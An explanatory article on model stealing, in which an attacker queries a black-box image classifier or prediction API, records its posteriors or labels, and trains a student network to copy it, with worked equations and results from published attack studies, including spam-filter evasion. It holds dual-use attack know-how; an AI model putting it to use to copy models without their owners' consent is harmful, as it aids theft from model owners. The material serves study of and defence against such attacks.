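# Model stealing by training a student on a victim model's predictions

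## The victim, the attacker and the prediction interface

Model stealing, or model extraction, means copying a machine learning model that the attacker can use but cannot look inside. The attacker sends inputs to this model, called the victim or teacher, records its predictions and trains a second model, the student, to reproduce them. The attack matters commercially because many companies sell a model's predictions one query at a time and keep the model itself on their own servers. In *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025) gathered 97 papers that introduce a method for stealing a model's behaviour. Of these, 47 attack image classifiers, which sort images into categories, and the rest cover text, graphs, recommender systems and other fields.

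### What a classifier returns

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph, and assigns it to one of K classes on a fixed list, such as species of bird. A neural network does this in two stages. Its layers first turn the pixels into K raw scores, one per class, which can be any real numbers. These scores are the logits. The softmax function then turns the logits z into probabilities p:

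pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the K terms sum to 1. The resulting list is the posterior. Suppose a network that classifies birds as wren, finch, robin or heron gives a photograph the logits 4, 2.5, 1 and −1. Softmax turns these into 0.78, 0.17, 0.04 and 0.01. The hard label is only the name of the most probable class, here "wren".

A precise posterior reveals almost everything in the logits. The natural log of the ratio of two entries equals the difference between their logits (ln(0.78/0.17) is about 1.5, which is 4 − 2.5), so anyone can recover the logits up to a constant added to all of them. The hard label reveals far less, because a photograph to which the network assigned nearly equal probabilities of wren and finch would produce the same word.

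Whoever runs the prediction interface decides how much of this to send out. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, distinguish five levels, which look like this for the photograph of the wren:

| What the interface reveals | Answer to one query |
|---|---|
| Hard label | wren |
| Label and score | wren 0.78 |
| Top-k scores (k = 2) | wren 0.78, finch 0.17 |
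| All scores (the posterior) | 0.78, 0.17, 0.04, 0.01 |
| Logits | 4, 2.5, 1, −1 |

*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) found that the paid services of Google, Amazon, Microsoft and BigML all returned high-precision confidence values along with the label at the time. Queries were cheap. Google let a model's owner charge other users a minimum of $0.50 per 1,000 predictions, and the same number cost between $0.10 and $5 on BigML, depending on the subscription. A customer of such a service has black-box access, which means they can submit inputs and receive outputs but cannot see the model's weights, architecture or training data.

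### The two players

*Knockoff Nets* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2018) describes the attack as a game between two players. The owner of the victim model moves first. To build a bird species classifier, for example, the owner collects photographs of birds, has experts label them, trains a network and picks the version with the best accuracy on held-out test images. The owner then puts this network online as a black box that returns a posterior for any image. Each query costs the user money or takes time to answer.

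The attacker starts with their own collection of images, which need not be related to birds. They choose images from it, either at random or by a rule that uses the answers so far to pick the next query, and send them to the victim. The number of images they can send is the query budget, B. The attacker stores each image with the victim's answer, and these B pairs make up the transfer set. The attacker then chooses an architecture and trains the student to reproduce the stored answers. These answers replace hand labeling, for which the victim's owner had to hire experts.

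The attacker in this game knows very little:

- the victim's architecture, weights and training settings are unknown;
- so are the images on which the owner trained and tested it;
- so, possibly, is the meaning of the K outputs.

An attacker can train a student without knowing what the victim's classes are called. For example, the student can learn to put a high number in position 37 whenever the victim does, even if the attacker doesn't know that position 37 stands for a grebe. An attacker who later needs the names can usually work them out by sending pictures to the victim and looking at its answers, as Jagielski and colleagues point out.

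In *Knockoff Nets*, by Orekondy and colleagues, the attacker wants a student that does well on the owner's task, measured on the owner's test images, which the attacker never sees. Using few queries is a secondary goal. The set-up resembles distillation, the ordinary engineering practice of training a small network on the outputs of a large one. But an engineer distilling their own model can usually read its logits and has the true labels and original training images, none of which are available to this attacker.

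An attacker who knows this little may not be the right one to study. Jagielski and colleagues argue that researchers should usually assume the attacker knows as much about the task as the model's designer, and public datasets and pretrained networks are available for many tasks. The choice depends on the purpose of the experiment. If an attacker who knows almost nothing succeeds, the vulnerability is serious, but stopping only such an attacker is weak evidence that a defence works. Oliynyk and colleagues found that only a small fraction of the 47 image-classifier papers explicitly defined the attacker's knowledge and abilities, and some of those ran experiments under different conditions. Oliynyk and colleagues therefore had to infer most of the assumptions from the experiments.

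Attackers also differ in their motives. Tramèr and colleagues list attackers who want to stop paying for queries, learn something about private training data, or evade a spam or malware detector by practising on a copy. An attacker who wants to avoid query fees needs only a student that is as accurate as the victim, while one who wants to evade a detector needs a student that also makes the victim's mistakes.

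Papers use different names for the victim, the student and the transfer set, but the names don't indicate different attacks. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2023) collected the synonyms in *I Know What You Trained Last Summer*. The victim is also called the target, oracle, secret or mentor model; the student is called the substitute, surrogate, copycat, knockoff or clone; and the transfer set is called the fake, thief or surrogate dataset.

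### Copying behaviour and recovering parameters

A student can make predictions similar to the victim's without sharing any of its weights. Recovering the victim's weights is a separate goal, which is easy for the simplest classifiers.

Take logistic regression, which separates two classes. The model has one weight for each of the d features of the input, plus an offset β, and it returns the probability

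p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + β)))

of the first class, where w·x is the sum of the features multiplied by their weights. Rearranging gives

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + β

The left side, the log-odds, can be computed from the interface's answer. The right side is linear in the d + 1 unknowns. Tramèr and colleagues observed that d + 1 queries are therefore enough to solve for all of them, as long as no query's equation follows from the others.

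With two features, three queries do it. Suppose the hidden values are w₁ = 2, w₂ = −1 and β = 0.5.

| Query (x₁, x₂) | Returned p | Log-odds | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.6225 | 0.5 | β = 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.9241 | 2.5 | w₁ + β = 2.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0.3775 | −0.5 | w₂ + β = −0.5 |

Subtracting the first equation from the other two gives w₁ = 2 and w₂ = −1. Any three points that do not lie on one straight line would also have worked. If the interface had rounded p to two decimals, the same calculation would have given 1.95, −0.98 and 0.49, a close but inexact copy. If it had returned hard labels, the attacker would know only that the first two points fall on one side of the boundary and the third on the other, which is true of infinitely many models.

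Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average, and at most 113, to copy a two-class model in their experiments, and the copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. At Google's prices, the queries cost less than ten cents. The cost does not depend on the size of the owner's training set. They also attacked models they had trained in their own accounts on Amazon's live service, and extracted a model for recognising handwritten digits with 650 queries in 70 seconds.

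The algebra breaks down as soon as the network has a hidden layer. For two classes and one hidden layer, the log-odds become

Σₖ aₖ · max(0, wₖ·x + bₖ) + c

where each term is one hidden unit and max(0, ·), the rectified linear unit or ReLU, passes positive values on and replaces negative ones with zero. Now the unknown a's multiply the unknown w's, so the equations are no longer linear. Worse, which units are switched on for a given input depends on the very weights that the attacker is looking for. Elimination gets nowhere with such a system. What remains is to guess some weights, compare the guess's answers with the victim's and adjust step by step, and this search can settle on a network that fits the answers fairly well without matching the victim.

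Tramèr and colleagues copied a network with 20 hidden units and 2,225 unknown parameters by using gradient descent to fit a second network to the victim's recorded answers. With one query per parameter, the copy agreed with the victim on 98.68% of test inputs, and with five per parameter, on 99.96%. This is training a student, although their section is titled "equation solving".

Even perfect agreement between the student's and victim's predictions would not reveal the victim's weights. Doubling a hidden unit's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged for every input. So does swapping two units or adding one that never activates. Jagielski and colleagues conclude that an attacker who sees only inputs and outputs cannot identify the victim's exact parameters. Such an attacker can at most recover one of the many networks that behave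 identically. *Extraction meets Distillation* (Biswas, Ojha and colleagues, 2026) also explains why matching predictions do not identify a network's parameters.

For small networks, an attacker can find a member of that family directly, without training. As the input to a ReLU network moves along a straight line, the output changes at a constant rate until a hidden unit switches on or off, and then the slope jumps. Jagielski and colleagues search for these jumps and compare the slopes on either side of each, which gives the weights leading into that unit, apart from their scale and sign. They then work out the signs and solve for the output layer with ordinary least squares. The method works on networks with a single hidden layer and needs logits as 64-bit numbers.

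Later work has gone further, but not to the kind of networks that companies sell. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) reports that an earlier team extracted a ReLU network with 1.2 million parameters. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) uses only hard labels to extract networks with four and six hidden layers of 16 units each. The copies agree with their victims on over 98% of 100,000 inputs, but those inputs are random noise, not the images the victims were trained on. According to *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026), polynomial-time attacks of this type still depend on high-precision arithmetic, typically 64-bit, and on relatively small and simple architectures. This rules out the larger 16-bit convolutional networks used in that paper's experiments. Training a student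 therefore remains the practical way to copy a large image classifier.

### From spam filters to student models

The idea of learning a classifier by querying it is older than paid prediction services. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) describes a spammer who sends messages to a test account to see which ones get through. The filter is linear, meaning it adds up the weights of a message's features and blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold. The spammer sees only whether each message was blocked, which is a hard label.

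This is still enough to find the weights when features can take any value. The spammer starts with one blocked message and one accepted message, and changes the first into the second one feature at a time. At some step the verdict flips, which shows that the feature just changed has a nonzero weight, and the direction of the flip shows its sign. The spammer then repeatedly halves the interval between that feature's old and new values to find a message almost exactly on the threshold. Next, they move the same feature one unit towards the accepted side, which puts the message below the threshold by a known amount. Starting from this message each time, they change one of the other features until the verdict flips. The less a feature has to change, the larger its weight relative to that of the first feature. The number of queries grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

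Real spam filters mostly check whether a word is present or absent, with no values in between. Lowd and Meek prove that in this case even determining whether a given word can change the verdict is NP-complete, so no known method does it efficiently in general. Their spammer doesn't need a full copy of the filter, only a low-cost disguise for one message. In attacks on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages, more than half of the successful runs found a disguise within 17% of the lowest possible cost. The median number of queries ranged from about 9,000 to 261,000, depending on the filter and the list of words the spammer tried. These counts are only loosely comparable with the 41 queries of 2016 because the tasks differ, but Tramèr and colleagues found that seeing only labels required up to 100 times as many queries in their multiclass and neural-network tests.

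Student training became the main method of model stealing when the victims became deep networks. Nicolas Papernot and colleagues trained substitute networks on a victim's labels, but their goal was to craft inputs that fool the victim. Others trained deep networks to imitate simple text classifiers. In *Copycat CNN*, Correia-Silva, Berriel and colleagues (2018) then copied one deep image classifier into another using hard labels on unrelated photographs, and claimed to be the first to do so. Within the year, *Knockoff Nets* used posteriors instead of labels and did not require the attacker to know the victim's architecture. In 2019 Jagielski and colleagues attacked a network of 193 million parameters that had been trained on a billion Instagram images. Their attacker had only 1.3 million public photographs, treated as unlabelled, and access to the network's answers.

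## How a student model learns from the victim's posteriors

Once the attacker has stored the victim's answers, training the student is ordinary supervised learning. The attacker queries the victim only once for each image, and the student can then train on the same images dozens of times.

### One training step

Take a victim that sorts photographs into three classes: wren, finch and robin. One step of training goes like this:

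1. The attacker sends a photograph to the victim and records the posterior, p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1).
2. The student computes logits for the same photograph, and softmax turns them into its own posterior, q = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2).
3. A loss function condenses the difference between p and q into a single number.
4. The training program computes the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss would change with each of the student's weights.
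5. The program moves every weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss.

In practice the program averages the gradient over a batch of images before each update.

Orekondy and colleagues used the standard loss for this, the cross-entropy:

H(p, q) = −Σₖ pₖ ln qₖ

With a human label, p is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest, so only one term of the sum survives. With a posterior, every class contributes in proportion to the victim's probability for it. For this photograph the loss is

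−(0.7 ln 0.5 + 0.2 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.2) = 0.887

The loss cannot fall to zero, however good the student gets. A student that matched the victim exactly would still have a loss of −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ = 0.802. This is the entropy of the victim's posterior, H(p), which measures how spread out the posterior is. What remains above this floor is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

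KL(p ‖ q) = Σₖ pₖ ln(pₖ / qₖ) = H(p, q) − H(p) = 0.887 − 0.802 = 0.085

The entropy depends only on the victim's stored answer, so changing the student's weights doesn't affect it. Minimising the cross-entropy is therefore the same as minimising the KL divergence, which is zero only when the two posteriors are identical.

The gradient is simple too. Since ln qₖ equals zₖ − ln Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), where z are the student's logits, and since the entries of p sum to 1, the cross-entropy is

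H(p, q) = −Σₖ pₖ zₖ + ln Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Differentiating with respect to one logit zᵢ gives −pᵢ from the first term and exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), which is qᵢ, from the second:

∂H/∂zᵢ = qᵢ − pᵢ

For the photograph, the gradient of the loss with respect to the student's logits is (−0.2, 0.1, 0.1), so the logit for wren should go up and the other two should go down. The program then works backwards through the layers to find how much each weight contributed. If it could instead subtract the gradient directly from the logits, the student's posterior would move to about (0.57, 0.26, 0.17), and the loss would fall from 0.887 to 0.838.

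### What the hard label leaves out

If the interface returns only the word "wren", the student has to treat the victim's answer as (1, 0, 0). The gradient is then (−0.5, 0.3, 0.2). It still raises wren and lowers the others, but the two kinds of answer soon lead the student in different directions:

| Student's posterior | Gradient from the victim's posterior | Gradient from the hard label |
|---|---|---|
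| (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | (−0.2, 0.1, 0.1) | (−0.5, 0.3, 0.2) |
| (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | (0, 0, 0) | (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1) |
| (0.7, 0.05, 0.25) | (0, −0.15, 0.15) | (−0.3, 0.05, 0.25) |

In the second row, the student already agrees with the victim. Training on the posterior therefore leaves the student unchanged, while training on the hard label still moves it towards complete certainty. In the third row, the student gives wren the right probability but has finch and robin the wrong way round. Training on the posterior corrects this by raising finch and lowering robin. Training on the hard label lowers both, because the label only identifies the victim's top answer.

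The smaller probabilities in the victim's posteriors carry information about which classes resemble each other. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, give the example of a photograph of a BMW. A good classifier is very unlikely to label it a garbage truck, but that mistake is still many times more probable than labelling it a carrot. The classifier learned these ratios from its whole training set, and a student can learn them from a much smaller number of the classifier's predictions.

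A student can learn to recognize a class without seeing any examples of it. Hinton and colleagues trained a small network on a large network's posteriors for handwritten digits, after removing every 3 from the transfer set. The small network could learn about the digit 3 only from the probability of 3 in the posteriors of other digits. It made 206 errors on the test images, 133 of them on the 1,010 threes. Most of these errors occurred because training had left the offset for class 3, a constant added to that class's logit, much too low. When the researchers raised the offset, the network got all but 14 of the threes right. With a transfer set of only 7s and 8s, the error rate was 47.3%, and adjusting the offsets cut it to 13.2%. An attacker whose images lack some of the victim's classes is in a similar position, but the researchers chose the offsets using the test set, which the attacker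 doesn't have.

The same paper compares posteriors with hard labels on a speech recogniser, an 85-million-parameter network that classifies short frames of audio. Trained with hard labels on about 700 million examples, the network classified 58.9% of test frames correctly. With hard labels on 3% of those examples, it reached only 44.5%, and the researchers had to stop training early because accuracy then dropped sharply. A student trained on the same 3% with posteriors from the fully trained network reached 57.0% and needed no early stopping. This case is favourable to the student because the examples came from the teacher's own training data.

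Students that copy image classifiers also learn better from posteriors than from labels. *Attackers Can Do Better* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2025) reviewed 44 papers, and every one that compared the two got a better student from posteriors. But the advantage depends on the victim's predictions being somewhat uncertain. *Using Knowledge Distillation to improve interpretable models in a retail banking context* (2022) points out that when a teacher is too accurate and confident, its posteriors begin to look like hard labels.

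### Temperature, rounding and truncation

Even a confident posterior can contain useful information in the ratios between its small probabilities. Hinton and colleagues describe a handwritten 2 to which a model assigns a probability of 10⁻⁶ of being a 3 and 10⁻⁹ of being a 7, while for another 2 it may be the reverse. These ratios show which 2s look like 3s and which look like 7s. But probabilities this close to zero have almost no influence on the cross-entropy, so the student learns little from them.

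Their remedy is to divide the logits by a number T, the temperature, before applying softmax:

pᵢ = exp(vᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(vⱼ / T)

where v are the teacher's logits. At T = 1 this is the ordinary softmax, and higher values flatten the result. At T = 20, the probabilities of 2, 3 and 7 for the first handwritten digit become roughly 0.54, 0.27 and 0.19, leaving out the other seven digits. The student trains at the same temperature and goes back to T = 1 for use.

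The gradient on the student's logits is now (qᵢ − pᵢ) / T. At high temperatures the difference qᵢ − pᵢ also shrinks in proportion to 1/T, so the gradient shrinks with 1/T². If the logits of each network average zero for each image, the gradient approaches

(zᵢ − vᵢ) / (K T²)

where K is the number of classes. The student is then simply matching the teacher's logits. This isn't always desirable, because the teacher's own training puts almost no constraint on very negative logits, and they may be mostly noise. In the digit experiments, students with at least 300 units in each of their two hidden layers did about equally well at any temperature above 8. Students with only 30 units per layer did best between 2.5 and 4.

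An attacker cannot change the temperature inside the victim, but can apply one to a precise posterior afterward. Raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to 1 gives the same numbers as dividing the logits by T before the softmax. Orekondy and colleagues did not do this and trained their students at T = 1.

If the interface rounds to four decimals, the posterior of the handwritten 2 becomes 1 for "2" and 0 for both "3" and "7". Raising these values to a power can't recover the difference between "3" and "7", because zero raised to any positive power is still zero. The photograph with the posterior (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) loses nothing. Rounding therefore removes the most information from the posteriors of the images the victim is most confident about.

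If the victim returns only its top few scores, the attacker may not be able to recover the rest. With three classes, the top two scores determine the third, because all three sum to 1. With 200 species of bird and top scores of 0.7 and 0.2, the attacker knows that the other 198 species share the remaining 0.1, but not how it is divided. The attacker can spread it evenly over them, or set them to zero and rescale the top two. Either way, the student trains on values for those 198 species that the attacker filled in.

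### Theft and ordinary distillation

Hinton and colleagues wanted to make models cheaper to run. In their main speech experiment, they trained ten networks, averaged their predictions and trained one network of the same size on the averages. The ten together classified 61.1% of test frames correctly and the single student 60.8%, compared with 58.9% for a network trained in the normal way. Model stealing uses the same loss function under different conditions:

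| | Ordinary distillation | Model stealing |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The engineer can reuse the teacher's | The attacker must find or make their own |
| True labels | Usually available | Missing, unless the attacker pays for them |
| Temperature | The engineer sets it for both networks | The interface fixes the victim's; the attacker can only rescale its answers |
| Access to the teacher | Weights and hidden layers | Inputs and outputs |
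| Consent | The owner runs or permits the training | The owner has not agreed |

Hinton and colleagues got their best results by training the student on the correct labels as well as the teacher's posteriors. They added the ordinary cross-entropy with the labels to the loss, generally at a considerably lower weight than the cross-entropy with the posteriors. The gradient from the posteriors scales as 1/T², where T is the temperature, so they multiplied it by T² to keep the two terms balanced when they changed the temperature. A small student usually cannot match the teacher exactly, and the label term makes it err towards the correct answer. An attacker without true labels cannot use this term to correct the victim's mistakes.

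The attacker also has fewer distillation methods to choose from. In their review of 47 attacks on image classifiers, Oliynyk and colleagues explain that a method can be used for model stealing only if the student learns from the teacher's outputs alone and trains after the teacher has finished training. This excludes methods that match hidden layers or train the two networks together.

The training is the same whether or not the victim model's owner consents. An engineer compressing their own company's model and an attacker copying a competitor's could run the same program on the same stored predictions.

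### Why a student can match or beat its victim

As a reference, Orekondy and colleagues trained students on the victims' own training images with the victims' posteriors as labels, which is close to ordinary distillation. Three of the four students did worse than their victims, scoring 74.4% against 74.9% on indoor scenes, 70.3% against 76.5% on birds, and 54.3% against 58.1% on a scale of diabetic eye disease. The fourth did better than its victim, scoring 82.6% against 78.8% on 256 general object categories.

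Orekondy and colleagues attribute this gain to regularisation, meaning anything that keeps a network from fitting its training examples too closely. A posterior of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) regularises the student because it doesn't reward certainty. *Self-Knowledge Distillation with Progressive Refinement of Targets* (2020) also notes that a student with the same capacity as its teacher can do as well or better. It adds that label smoothing, a common regulariser that moves a little probability from the correct class to all the others, amounts to distillation from a teacher that gives every class the same probability for every input. Such a teacher contains no information about the task, so part of the benefit of soft labels may not come from what the teacher has learned.

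In the digit experiments of Hinton and colleagues, a student trained with soft labels was almost as accurate as its teacher. The teacher, a larger network, made 67 errors. The student, with 800 units in each hidden layer, made 146 errors when trained only on true labels without regularisation, and 74 when it was also trained to match the teacher's posteriors at T = 20.

But students can also beat victims that return only hard labels, where soft labels cannot be the explanation. The clearest examples come from *Attackers Can Do Better*. Oliynyk and colleagues trained three victims on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes:

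| Victim | Parameters | Starting weights | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleNet | about 5 million | random | 91.76% |
| ResNet-34 | about 21 million | random | 93.61% |
| ResNet-34 | about 21 million | pretrained on ImageNet | 97.14% |

ImageNet is a much larger collection of labelled photographs, and a network pretrained on it can already recognise many shapes and textures. The researchers trained 180 students against each victim, all from hard labels. They varied the student's architecture, the source of the images, the query budget (1,000 to 45,000) and the way of choosing queries. The architectures were SimpleNet, which started from random weights, and ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, which started from ImageNet weights.

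A ResNet-34 student trained on a ResNet-34 victim's predictions for 45,000 CIFAR-10 images reached 96.67% accuracy, compared with the victim's 93.61%, most likely because the student started from ImageNet weights. With this many images, all the pretrained students scored between 95.28% and 96.67%, beating both victims that had started from random weights. None of the students beat the pretrained victim.

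The choice of images probably helped too. They came from the victim's own training data, where a network's predictions are usually very close to the true labels, so the student had few wrong predictions to learn from. When the same student was trained on 45,000 images from CINIC-10, another dataset with the same ten classes, it reached 90.15% and no longer beat the victim. An attacker with the victim's training images and a better starting point than the victim had can therefore end up with the better model, but this attacker has far more to work with than one who knows almost nothing.

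### Which of the victim's errors the student inherits

If the victim returns only a hard label and mistakes a finch for a wren, the student trains on "wren" just as it trains on every correct answer. A posterior would reduce the effect of the mistake. If it gave wren 0.48 and finch 0.45, the student would learn that the bird looks like both.

Even with hard labels, the student models trained by Oliynyk and colleagues learned the victim's correct answers much better than its mistakes. A ResNet-34 victim classified 93.61% of the 10,000 test images correctly, and its ResNet-34 student agreed with it on 98.44% of those. The student gave the same wrong answer for only 135 (21.13%) of the 639 images the victim got wrong. It got 452 of the others right and gave a different wrong answer for the remaining 52. The student also misclassified 146 images that the victim had classified correctly, so about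 four in ten of its 333 errors matched the victim's.

A plausible reason is that a student generalises from thousands of answers at once. An isolated mistake has little effect among many correct answers for similar images, but a consistent mistake trains the student just as a correct rule would. The starting weights may also matter. The students repeated 51.40% of the errors when student and victim were both pretrained ResNet-34s, and 43.57% when both were SimpleNets with random starting weights. Oliynyk and colleagues suspect that training student and victim in the same way raised these rates.

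They also conclude that the victim's accuracy limits fidelity, the share of inputs on which student and victim give the same answer. Students learn correct answers more easily, so a victim that makes fewer mistakes is easier to copy. This is only a tendency, because a perfect copy of a poor model would have a fidelity of 100%. One of their own students, a ResNet-34, agreed with the SimpleNet victim on 91.95% of test images, slightly more than the 91.76% that the victim classified correctly. The evidence for the tendency is also weak, because they tested only three victims and only the most accurate one had pretrained weights.

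### Choosing the student's architecture

An attacker who cannot see the victim's architecture has to pick one for the student. Orekondy and colleagues recommend a reasonably complex standard image classifier, such as a ResNet or the older VGG. They argue that working out the victim's architecture is a separate problem from copying its behaviour, and that earlier distillation research found that students of many designs work well.

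Oliynyk and colleagues found more than ten papers that had tested how complex the student should be. Most concluded that it should be at least as complex as the victim, but in a few, the more complex students did worse. *Attackers Can Do Better* argues that the attacker should instead match the student's complexity to the amount and complexity of their data. The victim's owner may have chosen a network far larger than the task needs, and the student learns only from labelled images, not from the victim's architecture.

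The results for the two ResNets partly support this. With 1,000 CIFAR-10 queries, the smaller ResNet-18 was the better student against all three victims. Against the ResNet-34 victim with random starting weights, for example, it reached 82.31%, compared with 79.35% for a student with the victim's architecture. With 45,000 queries, ResNet-34 was the better student against all three, by 1.0 to 1.4 percentage points.

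To test the effect of complexity, the researchers also used CINIC-10 and a set of images from a generative model. They judged each set's complexity by comparing the student's accuracy on held-out images from that set with its accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test. A ResNet-18 student that copied SimpleNet with 45,000 CINIC-10 images scored 67.24% on held-out CINIC-10 images and 87.59% on the CIFAR-10 test, so CINIC-10 counts as harder than CIFAR-10. With generated images, the figures were 93.34% and 78.88%, so that set counts as easier. An attacker who tested the copy only on held-out generated images would overestimate its CIFAR-10 accuracy by more than 14 percentage points.

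Each set of images gives 15 comparisons between the two ResNets, one for each victim and query budget. The larger ResNet-34 had the higher test accuracy in 7 with generated images, 9 with CIFAR-10 and 11 with CINIC-10, which is the order expected from the argument. But the increase comes entirely from the two ResNet victims. Against SimpleNet, ResNet-34 was more accurate in 3, 3 and 2 of the 5 comparisons, so the victim still seems to matter. The measure of complexity is also indirect, since it depends on how well the students do.

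The SimpleNet students did far worse than the ResNets when queries were scarce, with 48% to 50% accuracy after 1,000 CIFAR-10 queries compared with 79% to 83%. But SimpleNet was also the only student without pretrained weights, so its architecture may not be the cause.

Later publications have not resolved the disagreement. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025), published five months after *Attackers Can Do Better*, states that the choice of architecture "fundamentally determines" whether an extraction can succeed. This is compatible with matching the student to the data, since both views treat the choice as important. The review of 47 attacks came out in the same month as the survey, but it shares three of its four authors with *Attackers Can Do Better* and includes no new experiments on the point. In the review, Oliynyk and colleagues do mention one advantage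 of copying the victim's architecture, which is that inputs designed to fool the student are more likely to fool the victim too. This helps an attacker who wants to evade a detector.

### Choosing the starting weights

Pretrained weights help when queries are expensive, because the student doesn't have to learn basic visual features from the victim's predictions. *Attackers Can Do Better* cites an earlier study by Zhang and colleagues in which students did much worse without pretrained weights. But the pretraining images in that study overlapped with the victim's training data, which gave the pretrained students an additional advantage.

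Oliynyk and colleagues also report that training the student in the same way as the victim helps. When SimpleNet students learned from 45,000 generated images, their fidelity was about 68% against each of the two victims trained from random weights, but only 51% against the pretrained ResNet-34. With CIFAR-10 images, fidelity hardly differed, at 90.61% and 91.41% against the first two victims and 90.33% against the pretrained one. Pretrained students did well against all three victims, so an attacker who doesn't know how the owner trained the victim loses little by starting from pretrained weights.

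This is hard to check against the wider literature. Of the 47 attack papers in the review, 29 do not state whether the student started from pretrained weights. Nine used random weights, seven used pretrained ones and two tried both. Only seven papers report this for the victim. None of the 47 tested vision transformers or the other newer architectures that, according to the review, led the CIFAR-10 rankings. The advice on architecture and starting weights therefore comes from older convolutional networks.

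## Transfer sets built from real data

Everything a student learns from its victim comes from the transfer set. For a query budget of B, this is the set of pairs

T = {(x₁, F(x₁)), (x₂, F(x₂)), …, (x_B, F(x_B))}

where xᵢ is an image and F(xᵢ) is the victim's posterior for it. An image need not belong to any of the victim's classes, in which case it has no true label at all.

Orekondy and colleagues print some entries from their attacks on four classifiers. All the images came from ImageNet:

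| Victim's task | Highest probabilities returned for one photograph |
|---|---|
| 256 kinds of object | Homer Simpson 0.81, refrigerator 0.07, stained glass 0.01 |
| 200 bird species | gadwall 0.65, nighthawk 0.06, horned lark 0.05 |
| 67 indoor scenes | gym 0.98, locker room 0.01, bowling alley 0.004 |
| 5 stages of diabetic eye disease | most severe stage 0.99, moderate 0.006, no disease 0.003 |

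ImageNet has no category for Homer Simpson, gadwalls (a kind of duck), gyms or retinas. The eye-disease classifier still gave an ImageNet photograph a 99% probability of the most severe stage. Softmax makes the five probabilities sum to 1, so the classifier cannot output "not an eye". The answer is worthless as a diagnosis, but it accurately records what the network computes for that image, which is all that training a student requires.

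### Related and unrelated images

In their review of 47 attacks on image classifiers, Oliynyk and colleagues sort the attacker's data into four types. Against a classifier of bird species, they would look like this:

- original data, from the same distribution as the owner's training photographs;
- problem-domain data, such as bird photographs from another source;
- non-problem-domain data, such as photographs of kitchens and cars;
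- no real data at all, only images that the attacker generates.

Of the 47 papers, 17 used original data and only a handful used problem-domain data. The literature therefore mostly covers the two ends of the range and rarely the middle, where an attacker knows what the victim model is for and collects suitable pictures from the web.

Mazeika, Li and Forsyth (2022), in *How to Steer Your Adversary*, a paper about a defence, use a simpler division. Their distribution-aware attacker sends images that share content with the victim's training data, and their knowledge-limited attacker sends images that do not. They built the related sets by picking out matching ImageNet categories by hand. With no defence in place, the students reached these accuracies:

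| Victim's task | Victim | Student, unrelated images | Student, related images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.0% | 89.8% (from CIFAR-100) | 91.0% (183,763 images) |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.0% | 55.5% (from CIFAR-10) | 64.5% (161,653 images) |
| 200 bird species | 81.4% | 58.7% (from Caltech-256) | 59.7% (30,000 images) |

CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 other classes, and Caltech-256 is the set of 256 kinds of object from the Knockoff Nets experiments. The gap is 9 points in the middle row but only about one point in the other two, so Mazeika and colleagues' description of the distribution-aware attacks as far more effective fits only the middle row. Even that row doesn't isolate the effect of related content, because CIFAR-10 has only ten classes and 50,000 training images, less than a third as many as the related set. "Unrelated" is also a matter of degree, since Caltech-256 includes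 swans, hummingbirds and a few other birds.

### The Knockoff Nets experiments

The main evidence that unrelated photographs are enough comes from *Knockoff Nets*. Orekondy and colleagues trained four victims, all ResNet-34 networks that started from ImageNet weights. The training sets were fairly small, with about 23,000 images for the 256 objects, 6,000 for the birds, 14,000 for the indoor scenes and 34,000 for diabetic retinopathy, the eye disease. The students were also ResNet-34 networks with ImageNet weights. The attacker drew queries from one of three pools:

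- ImageNet, with 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories;
- a part of OpenImages, with about 550,000 photographs from the website Flickr in 600 categories;
- a combined pool of 2.2 million images, which adds the training images of all four victims to the two public collections.

With 60,000 randomly chosen queries, the students scored as follows on the victims' test images. Brackets show relative accuracy, which is the student's accuracy divided by the victim's.

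| Source of queries | 256 objects | 200 birds | 67 indoor scenes | Retinopathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Victim's accuracy) | 78.8% | 76.5% | 74.9% | 58.1% |
| ImageNet | 75.4% (0.96x) | 68.0% (0.89x) | 66.5% (0.89x) | 47.7% (0.82x) |
| OpenImages | 73.6% (0.93x) | 65.6% (0.86x) | 69.9% (0.93x) | 47.0% (0.81x) |
| Combined pool | 76.6% (0.97x) | 68.3% (0.89x) | 68.3% (0.91x) | 48.9% (0.84x) |

Guessing would score 20% on retinopathy and 0.5% on birds. The choice between ImageNet and OpenImages changed the relative accuracy by at most 0.04, so Orekondy and colleagues conclude that any large and diverse set of images makes a good transfer set. The combined pool did hardly better, although it contained the victims' training data, probably because that data was such a small part of the pool. The 6,000 bird photographs, for example, make up about 0.3% of it, so 60,000 random queries would include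 only about 160 of them.

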